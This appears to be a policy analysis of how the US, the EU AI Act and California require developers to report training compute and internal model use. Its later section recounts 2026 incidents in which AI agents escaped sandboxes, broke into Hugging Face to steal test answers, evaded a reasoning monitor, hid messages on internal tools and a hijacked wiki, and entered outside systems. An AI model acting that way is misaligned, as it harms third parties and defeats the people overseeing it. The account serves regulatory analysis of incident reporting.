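Testing for capability addresses the main complaint about Biden's threshold, that compute is a poor measure of danger. It can cover a fairly small model with exceptional hacking skills and exempt a huge but harmless one. But the government gets no notice of planned training runs, and it may have no way to test a model that the developer keeps internal. The tests are also narrower than the old reports, which covered biological weapons and self-replication as well as hacking. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly, though there are good reasons not to publish a detailed hacking test.

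Crowell & Moring call the order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market so far, partly because Biden's order never asked developers to hand over their models. This is a reasonable argument, since a month of working access to a model can reveal much more than its developer's summary of its own tests. However, the review is voluntary, unlike Biden's survey.

The new scheme is clearly a step backwards for internal workloads. Biden's order covered large clusters and models under development, whether or not the company meant to release them. The 2026 review covers neither clusters nor training plans. A company could use a covered model for its own research for a year, offer it for review 30 days before launch, and still comply. If the company never launched the model, it would not be reviewed.

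The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme could fall short in other ways if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows the government is willing to do this has a strong reason to volunteer, so refusals may be less likely than they sound.

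The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to produce the tests and the voluntary framework. They also had to define a covered frontier model, since the order did not. The order provided no new money and left unclear who would do much of the technical work. Since October, the stopgap spending law has barred agencies from starting activities that had no funding in the previous fiscal year, which makes it harder for any agency that had not already begun the work to do so. Outsiders have little evidence for judging how well the scheme has worked since August, because the tests are classified and participation is voluntary.

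### Bills that would create a federal duty

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service named two proposals that go beyond voluntary review. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, H.R. 6356, would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, then a discussion draft, would establish frameworks for transparency and assessment, and provide for security testing of frontier models.

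Either bill would put duties into statute, which neither president's order did. The Congressional Research Service describes both bills as being about evaluating models. Its summary mentions no duty to report training runs, clusters or how a company divides its compute, so neither bill looks like a revival of the 2023 scheme. If "deployment" in the first bill includes use by the developer's own staff, the duty to evaluate could apply to a model that the company never sells.

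H.R. 7688 is in a sense more relevant to compute reporting, though it is not an AI bill. It would renew the Defense Production Act for five years, so any later administration could again use the power that BIS used in 2024.

### Who can end a reporting duty, and how fast

A president can end an executive order alone, in a day, as Trump did.

An agency rule should be harder to remove than an executive order. To repeal one, the agency normally has to propose the repeal, take comments and publish a final decision, which takes months at least. If BIS had finished its rule before January 2025, the rule would have formally remained in force after Biden's order was revoked, because BIS had also based it on the Defense Production Act.

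The fate of another BIS rule suggests that this would not have helped much. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

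GAO decided that the announcement was a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Congress can therefore vote down the non-enforcement policy, but the president could veto the measure, and GAO's decision does not make Commerce enforce anything. GAO had reached a similar conclusion in January 2026 about the credit union regulator, which had announced in a press statement that some credit unions no longer had to report their overdraft fee income. The credit union case is closer to compute reporting because the duty was purely one of disclosure, and that duty also ended in practice as soon as the agency announced the change.

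BIS could have kept accepting the quarterly emails and asked only the least probing follow-up questions the rule allowed, without needing to issue a press release.

A statute is much harder to undo, because repeal takes both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. But the reporting ended even though it relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act. Section 705 of the Act was still fully in force on 21 January 2025, but it allowed the government to ask for reports without requiring it to, so the reporting depended on who was president. Later that year, the sunset clause ended the power to ask without requiring a vote.

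For a reporting duty to last, Congress therefore has to write into the statute who reports and what they report, preferably with no expiry date. But Congress is slow to update technical details. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. If that continues, a threshold that Congress fixed today would be 64 times too high in four years. Congress could let an agency adjust the threshold, but an agency free to raise it could do so until nobody has to report. The simplest fix is to let the agency lower the threshold on its own but require a new law to raise it.

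## What must developers document about training compute under the EU AI Act?

The EU set its reporting duties by statute in the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Two of those rules require developers to count training compute. Article 53 requires a company to keep a file on each model, including a compute figure, and to give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, any parts it requests. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission, unprompted, when a model's training compute has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP.

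That threshold is a tenth of the American one. About 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach it in a month.

### The file and the notice

Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires developers to document, among other things, the compute used for training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A company that does not know how much energy a model used can work it out from the compute, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.

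The company must have the file ready when it places the model on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in a commercial activity. It must then keep the file up to date. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies must also prepare a second set of documents for firms that build products on the model, and provide it without being asked. The AI Office sees the first file only if it requests it, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. A company could therefore comply with Article 53 for years without any official reading its compute figure. Open-source models can be exempt from both sets of documents, unless they belong to the most capable class, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk".

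Article 52 requires companies to notify the European Commission about general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to this class, and the company has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses that threshold or after it becomes known that the model will cross it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that a company should estimate the total before pre-training begins, since developers allocate chips to large runs well in advance. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two weeks start then. Otherwise, the company must keep monitoring the total during training and for the rest of the model's life.

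This is much faster than the quarterly emails BIS planned. In the earlier example, a company decides on 20 April to start a month-long run on 1 May. Its next notice to BIS would have been due on 15 July. Under Article 52, it would have to notify the Commission by 4 May, three days into the run. This assumes the company plans to put the model on the EU market, although *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope.

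The notice contains only the compute estimate and a description of how the company arrived at it, whereas the US order also required information on who held the weights and what the red-team tests had found. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for complying with the Act, must provide more. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a signatory has to confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notice and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after that.

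A company can use the notice to argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, for instance because it is much weaker than the most advanced models. The company has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The company cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing a risk that the model still poses.

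### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its range of abilities and includes no compute threshold in the definition. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This test is indicative, so a model can meet it and still fall outside the rules. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. A model trained with less compute than the threshold can also be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

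The figure is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It was 10^22 in the consultation draft, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it because several of its smaller reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not consider those models representative of the ones the Act is meant to cover.

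Using compute lets the Commission set one threshold instead of separate ones for model size and training data. For example, one of its reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but used more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. Ranking them by parameters alone would put the first model higher.

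A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the figure covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To determine whether a model is in the systemic-risk class, the company must use cumulative training compute, which is broader. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on training a model and another 5 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data for it. The narrow count is 6 × 10^24, but the cumulative count is 1.1 × 10^25, so the company has to notify.

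### What the documentation form asks for

The Code's Transparency Chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form* that turns Annex XI's requirements into fields to fill in. Signatories can use a different layout but must record at least the same information. The form specifies who may see each entry, and several entries call for a more precise figure for the AI Office than for national authorities.

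| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | A range, such as one to three months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | Same as AI Office | Nothing |
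| Compute for a benchmark inference task | FLOP, to two significant figures | Same as AI Office | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |

Developers don't have to tell firms that build on their models about the compute used in training. That seems reasonable, since a company adding a chatbot to its website needs to know what inputs the model accepts but has little use for a FLOP count.

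The AI Office can roughly check the compute figure against the form's other entries. The form's sample entry for training time is 4 × 10^5 chip-days on Nvidia A100s plus 2 × 10^5 on H100s. If the A100s peak at 3 × 10^14 operations a second, the speed the Commission uses in its own examples, and both kinds of chip run at 40 per cent of peak, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that reported those chip-days with a training total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would need to explain the discrepancy. The check is loose, though, because an entry of 2 × 10^5, given to one significant figure, could mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000 chip-days.

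The inference entry is of limited use for tracking internal workloads because it doesn't measure how much inference a company runs. The company picks a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens on 64 A100s, and states how much compute it takes. For a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token, the answer would be about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, whether the company ran the task once or a billion times.

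The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to update their documentation when the facts change and to keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market. They must also protect the records from unintended alterations. An investigator could therefore see how a compute figure changed over time, although the company holds all the versions.

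Under the form's terms, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and can ask only for the items strictly necessary for its task. It also sets the deadline for a response. Firms building on a model can ask for additional information they need and should normally get it within 14 days. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation but does not require it.

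### What goes into the total

The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so in practice they set the rules for counting training compute. But they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A company should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run and treats any later development by the same company as part of the same model. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages, as it might have under the BIS draft. If a company builds a model by merging or starting from existing weights, it must also count the compute used to train those weights.

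The total also includes some inference. When a company trains a model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it has to count the compute used to generate that data, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. The counting rules contain nothing about the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the general rule almost certainly covers them, since the model learns from them.

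The Commission then lists examples of compute that a company can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming;
- research that improves the model only through what humans learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- training the parent models used in distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs;
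- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning;
- repeating calculations during training to save memory.

Some of these exclusions are narrower than they look. Suppose a company trains a 100-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens of private data generated by a trillion-parameter model. Training the smaller model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 10^26 FLOP used to train the larger model is excluded from the smaller model's total, but the roughly 10^25 FLOP used to generate the data is included. The total is therefore about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company has to notify the Commission.

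If the company published the data, the total would drop back to 3 × 10^24. The Commission made this exclusion because developers may not be able to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That makes sense for text collected from the web, but not for text the developer generated itself. Few companies would give competitors five trillion tokens from a strong model just to avoid sending a notice, so the loophole probably matters little at the frontier.

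The exclusion covers the compute used to train reward models but does not mention the compute used to run them. If a large model grades millions of attempts, the grading contributes to the trained model's capabilities, so its compute should probably count. A test that only measures how dangerous a finished model is would be excluded as "purely diagnostic", but a test is harder to exclude if its scores are used to automatically select the model's next training data.

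### Calculating the number

A company can estimate training compute with any method it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent, and it must document its assumptions. The Commission describes two methods, and both count every operation equally, whatever its number format, as the US order did.

The first method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieved. Suppose a company trains a model for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds, on 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Multiplying the four numbers gives 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which the company would report as 2.1 × 10^25. If the company changes the number of chips during training, it calculates each period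 separately and adds the results.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four to determine. The same run comes to 1.5 × 10^25 operations at 30 per cent utilisation and 2.6 × 10^25 at 50 per cent. Measured utilisation can also include work that the Commission excludes. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and calculates them again for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, an increase of a third. A company that measures utilisation on its chips has to subtract that extra work.

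The second method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

This is the 6ND rule of thumb, with P for the number of parameters because N already stands for chips. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the hardware estimate above. If the two methods gave very different answers for the same run, at least one of the inputs would be wrong.

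The Commission offers this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, entering the full trillion in the formula would overstate the compute twentyfold, so the company should count the operations the model actually performs.

The formula also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission considers this compute negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens the model takes in at once, a condition any modern language model easily meets. The condition looks like a mistake, because the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites, by Kaplan and colleagues, uses the model's width, which is far smaller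 than the number of parameters. For training on very long texts, including the long working sessions of AI agents, the formula can leave out a lot of compute.

The 30 per cent margin matters most near the threshold. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold without knowing that it had to notify. The margin also means that the two significant figures overstate the estimate's precision. If a company reports 2.1 × 10^25, the actual figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the permitted error is 3 × 10^26 in either direction, which is three times the amount of compute above which the US order would have required a report.

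Estimates made before training starts will inevitably have some margin of error. That margin is harder to justify when a company documents a finished model, because it has logs of what its chips did. The Commission could keep the 30 per cent margin for forecasts and ask for a smaller one once training is over.

### Lessons learnt by humans, or by agents

A company can exclude research compute if it improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training techniques, and failed attempts to generate synthetic data that produce nothing worth keeping.

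In July 2025 this was a sensible way to separate research from training. Researchers ran hundreds of small experiments to learn which settings worked better and used those settings in the large run, but nothing from the experiments went directly into the model.

In-house agents now do some of this work. Suppose that agents at some company propose the experiments, run them, read the results and edit the training code, while a researcher skims a summary, and the next model improves because of what the agents found. On a literal reading, the company can no longer exclude the compute used for those experiments, because the improvement did not come *only* through lessons that humans learned. The general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities would then cover the experiments and arguably also the inference the agents used to plan and analyse them.

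Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If most of the rest were counted, a model's reported compute could be several times higher without any change in how the company trained it.

There is a good case against the literal reading. The Commission seems to have wanted to separate compute that feeds into a model, through its data or weights, from compute that produces general knowledge. A better training technique is general knowledge whether a person or an agent discovers it. It may also improve every model the company trains afterwards, and the guidelines give no method for dividing an experiment's compute among those models. It would also be odd to count an experiment when an agent reads the results but not when a researcher does.

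The literal reading still fits the words better. The Commission could have excluded "exploratory research" without mentioning humans, and it set out a broad general rule before listing the exceptions. Automated tuning raised the same issue before agents became common. If software tries a thousand mixtures of training data and passes the best one straight to the main run, no human has learnt anything. But the Commission probably did not have large numbers of research agents in mind. A company that excluded the agents' compute and documented its reasons would be hard to fault, especially since the guidelines are not binding.

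Companies could also easily get round the literal reading by having a researcher approve each change that the agents recommend. They could then say that a human learnt the lesson, even if each approval took ten seconds.

The guidelines also don't clearly separate selection from failed experiments. Suppose agents generate ten large batches of synthetic data, each using 10^25 FLOP, and the company trains on the best one. Under the guidelines, the company could treat this as selection, as in the example with 100 samples, and count 10^26 FLOP. It could also treat the other nine batches as failed experiments from which a human drew the lesson, and count only 10^25 FLOP.

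The largest developers have to notify on any reading, because their models are far above 10^25, but the choice of reading affects what their figures measure. On the literal reading, the EU total would begin to cover a company's internal research, including a good deal of work by in-house agents, which neither the US order nor the BIS draft would have counted. Because the total is a single number, an official could not tell whether a threefold increase came from a longer training run or from more agents. The Commission should ask companies to report research compute separately, which would avoid the argument about who learnt what and give the AI Office a more useful figure. It has room to do this because its guidelines allow the list of exclusions to change as technology evolves.

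### What changed in 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including through fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended many parts of the Act, took effect on 27 July. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XI unchanged, so the documentation and notification duties did not change. It did rewrite a paragraph on codes of practice. The old version let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The new version requires the Commission to assess the code and publish its assessment, and no longer mentions approval. That makes the Model Documentation Form less likely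 to become compulsory for companies that have not signed the Code.

The guidance on counting compute also seems unchanged. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had the July 2025 version.

Calls to change the 10^25 threshold go back further. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. In February 2026, LexisNexis (2026), in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, cited an internal Commission note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission had moved energy reporting down the list, so for now companies still choose and describe their own methods of measuring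 energy. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. No report of a new figure has appeared since.

People who call the 10^25 FLOP threshold outdated may want it raised or lowered. Leading models now use far more compute than that, so the threshold covers models well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. But developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, which is a reason to lower it. The Act defines the systemic-risk class by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, though someone worried about what a model can do, whatever its rank, would want to lower it.

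The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to object. This makes the threshold easy to update, but also easy to raise. If it rose to 10^26 FLOP, the largest developers would still have to notify the Commission, but a company training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to do so on the basis of compute.

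## Which rules reach a model used only inside the company?

The EU's duties on general-purpose models depend on a company placing a model on the market, while California's depend on a company training a very large model, even if outsiders never use it. A developer that keeps its best model in-house may therefore have to send California a risk summary every three months but have no duties under the EU rules for that model. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU rules exempt such models. Their disagreement began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

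### What counts as placing a model on the market

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. For AI systems, meaning models together with the software and tools that let them act, the Act also applies when a company puts one into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Article 2 does not mention putting models into service. On a plain reading, a company that builds a model and is its only user has not supplied it to anyone, so the duties on models do not apply.

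The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) supports this reading because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 also supports it. Recitals are explanatory notes at the start of the Act that help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Under recital 97, the duties begin once the model is on the market. They do not apply to a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

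Those conditions still let the rules reach some internal models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. On the Commission's reading, a company places a model on the market if it never releases the model but runs it on every message sent to its European chatbot to block dangerous requests. The same is true if the company uses a model only to sift job applications in Dublin, because this affects the applicants' rights.

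Agents that help build the company's next model are a harder case. If "essential" means that the product would stop working without them, they are not essential, because a chatbot keeps answering when the research agents are switched off. If it means that the company could not have made the product without them, they might be, and this becomes more plausible as agents write more of the code. The narrower meaning fits better, because under the wider one almost everything a company does to develop a product would count, and the exemption for purely internal processes would cover almost nothing.

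### When the duties begin

The two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before pre-training does. The duties to assess systemic risks and keep the model secure apply throughout the model's life, which the Commission counts from the large pre-training run. These timing rules don't by themselves establish that the Act covers every very large model from the day its training starts.

The lifecycle rule does not by itself bring a model under the Act. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) distinguishes between whether the Act covers a model and what a company must do with a covered model before releasing it. The lifecycle rule concerns only the second question. If the company intends to sell the model in the EU, its duties begin at pre-training, but if it never sells the model or otherwise places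 it on the market, those duties don't arise.

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If a company did the same today with a model it planned to sell, the AI Office would know about the model throughout those six months, and the company would have to assess the model's risks while staff were using it. If the company had planned to keep the model to itself and changed its mind in the fifth month, the AI Office might not learn of the model until then.

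The EU's early warning therefore depends on the company's plans, which the company is best placed to describe. The Commission could argue that release was foreseeable, because developers have eventually sold nearly all of their strongest models. That argument weakens if companies start keeping frontier models for themselves, as people inside Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly discussed.

The lifecycle rule does cover in-house variants of released models. Whatever a company develops from a given pre-training run counts as the same model, so these variants count as part of a model already on the market. Companies have many of them, including versions without the usual refusals. To avoid the rule, a company would need a new pre-training run, which is expensive. But this is the Commission's interpretation, and a court could reject it.

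### The case for covering internal use

Pistillo argues that the Act covers most internal deployment. His most persuasive argument depends on treating the model as part of an AI system. Staff almost always use a model inside a coding tool or an agent framework that gives it access to files, chips and other software, and the combination is a system. If people in the company's European offices use that system, the company has arguably put it into service for its own use in the EU. Recital 97 provides that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The Act's duties on models would then apply, even though nobody outside the company can use the model.

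However, the same recital contains the exemption for purely internal processes, under which the duties should "in any case" not apply. This wording suggests that the exemption overrides the rule about systems. If so, the question is again whether the internal work is essential to a product or affects anyone's rights.

Pistillo also considers a broader reading of "placing on the market". The Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", a phrase that covers use in a trader's own business under the EU's deforestation law. He doubts this reading because it would erase most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. In support of it, he cites the Commission's example of a model "used for internal processes", but the full example covers only processes that are essential to a product or affect people's rights, so it supports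 a narrower claim.

His argument from consequences is better. If the Act covers internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's in-house use of weak, specialised models but not its use of the strongest ones. That would be strange, because the Act reserves its heaviest model duties for the most capable class. But a law's wording can produce strange results, and legislators included "putting into service" for systems and left it out for models.

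A company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models that it develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It is unclear whether building better AI counts as scientific research in this sense. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production in a pilot plant as product development. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave in order to study misbehaviour would be science, while running agents to make the next model more capable would be product development. EU data protection law supports a broader reading, because it counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. The question matters little for frontier models, because a general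 model that also reviews contracts and fixes the company's website does not have science as its sole purpose.

Geography matters more, because all these arguments need some connection to the EU, such as staff in Paris using the model. The Act also covers foreign systems if their output is used in the EU, so Pistillo thinks that sending research results from in-house agents in California to the Paris office could be enough. A company could avoid the question by cutting its European staff off from both the model and its results, which would be much less inconvenient than opening the model to European regulators.

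As written, the Act most likely does not cover a model that a company trains from scratch, never releases, and uses only to speed up its own research in the United States. It probably does cover an internal version of a released model, or an unreleased model that helps run a service for Europeans. Its coverage of in-house research agents used from a European office is less clear, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

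### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter is for developers in the systemic-risk class. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to proceed with developing or using it only if they find those risks acceptable, so use counts separately from release. The chapter also suggests lighter evaluations at points during the model's life, chosen by measures such as the amount of training or inference compute.

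The chapter also comes closer than the Act to requiring companies to disclose what they do with their models internally. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model, describing how they have used and expect to use it, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. They must also outline the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that they plan to use to develop it further over the next six months. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

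The report on a released model could therefore reveal that an unreleased one is helping to improve it. But the description can be general, and the chapter does not require signatories to state how much computing the unreleased model uses. A model that stays in-house does not need its own report, because signatories have to report on a model only when they are about to place it on the market. Since the Code is a way of complying with the Act, a signatory could also argue that it made no commitment about models the Act does not cover.

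### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, quoted by Andrš, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

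*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, summarises a reconstruction that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. Their account is more worrying than the first ones. Copies of the models had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where they shared ways of getting out of their sandboxes. OpenAI found the board, wiped it and closed the holes, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The system for monitoring the models' written reasoning did not raise the alarm. The first usable signs came from infrastructure data, after unusually heavy model traffic caused an outage. In this case, infrastructure data was more useful than the models' reasoning, which is some evidence for the value of workload records.

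Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests, and by 9 September it had disclosed four such incidents. Anthropic said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Not all of the models were on sale. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, referred to an "internal research model" in a June incident. The office also asked whether anyone had kept the test environments' network logs and whose job it was to review them.

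### Who told Brussels?

The first accounts of how the EU found out seem to contradict each other. TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But a story on stock exchange operator Euronext's news feed quotes a Commission official saying that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public".

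Both accounts can be true. Benifei sits in Parliament, while the companies spoke to the Commission, which had no obvious reason to share a confidential briefing with members of Parliament. The official had direct knowledge of what the Commission received, so OpenAI probably did tell the EU's regulator before publishing its blog post. It is unclear how long before, or whether the Commission knew before Hugging Face's own announcement on 16 July.

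A private briefing is not a formal incident report, and the official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". OpenAI has since filed a formal report about a different case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages in roughly 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls this the first serious incident report of the new enforcement era. The Commission would not say when it received the report. The takeover happened in the spring, and OpenAI did not publicly confirm it until 5 September.

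In a third case, known as RubyGems, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI thus handled three incidents quite differently within a few months. This may be partly because nobody is sure when the reporting duty applies.

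### Did the Act apply?

Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank CEP, thinks the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market. The breach involved an unreleased model in an internal test. Küsters considers this a gap that should be closed, because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities usually happen before release. He points out that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

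Other lawyers have also argued that the research exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), however, maintains that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Andrš takes the broader view that the Act may cover models that never leave the company.

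GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is a good reason to side with Bastians and Herbosch on this incident. Sol was OpenAI's flagship model by late July. If it was already on the EU market when the agents escaped, a model with full duties under the Act took part in the attack, and an exemption for testing before market placement would not cover it. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents and has no exception for those in which another model did more of the damage, so it would not help OpenAI to reply that the unreleased model did most of it. The duty to report would also apply if both models came from one pre-training run, because the Commission could then treat them as a single model.

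Küsters would probably be right if the test had included an unreleased model from a new pre-training run instead of Sol. The EU's right to be told about an escaped agent would then depend on which models the company happened to include in the test, which is a poor way to decide it.

Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it is unlikely to help the Commission, even for a break-in at a real company. The Act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data about a system. OpenAI was trying to keep its agents in a sandbox, and Anthropic believed its models were in a simulation.

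The harm may also not have been serious enough. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Code is more helpful for a hacking case because it gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither sets an obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that does no measurable damage, like the takeover of the wiki.

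The AI Office has sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests do not settle the argument, because each company has other models that are clearly on the market, and the Office may ask about those whatever it thinks of the unreleased ones.

### What California asks about internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids most of these difficulties because it applies to companies that train large models, whether or not they put them on the market. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages, as it might have done under the BIS draft. Compute used by in-house agents counts only if it is part of training.

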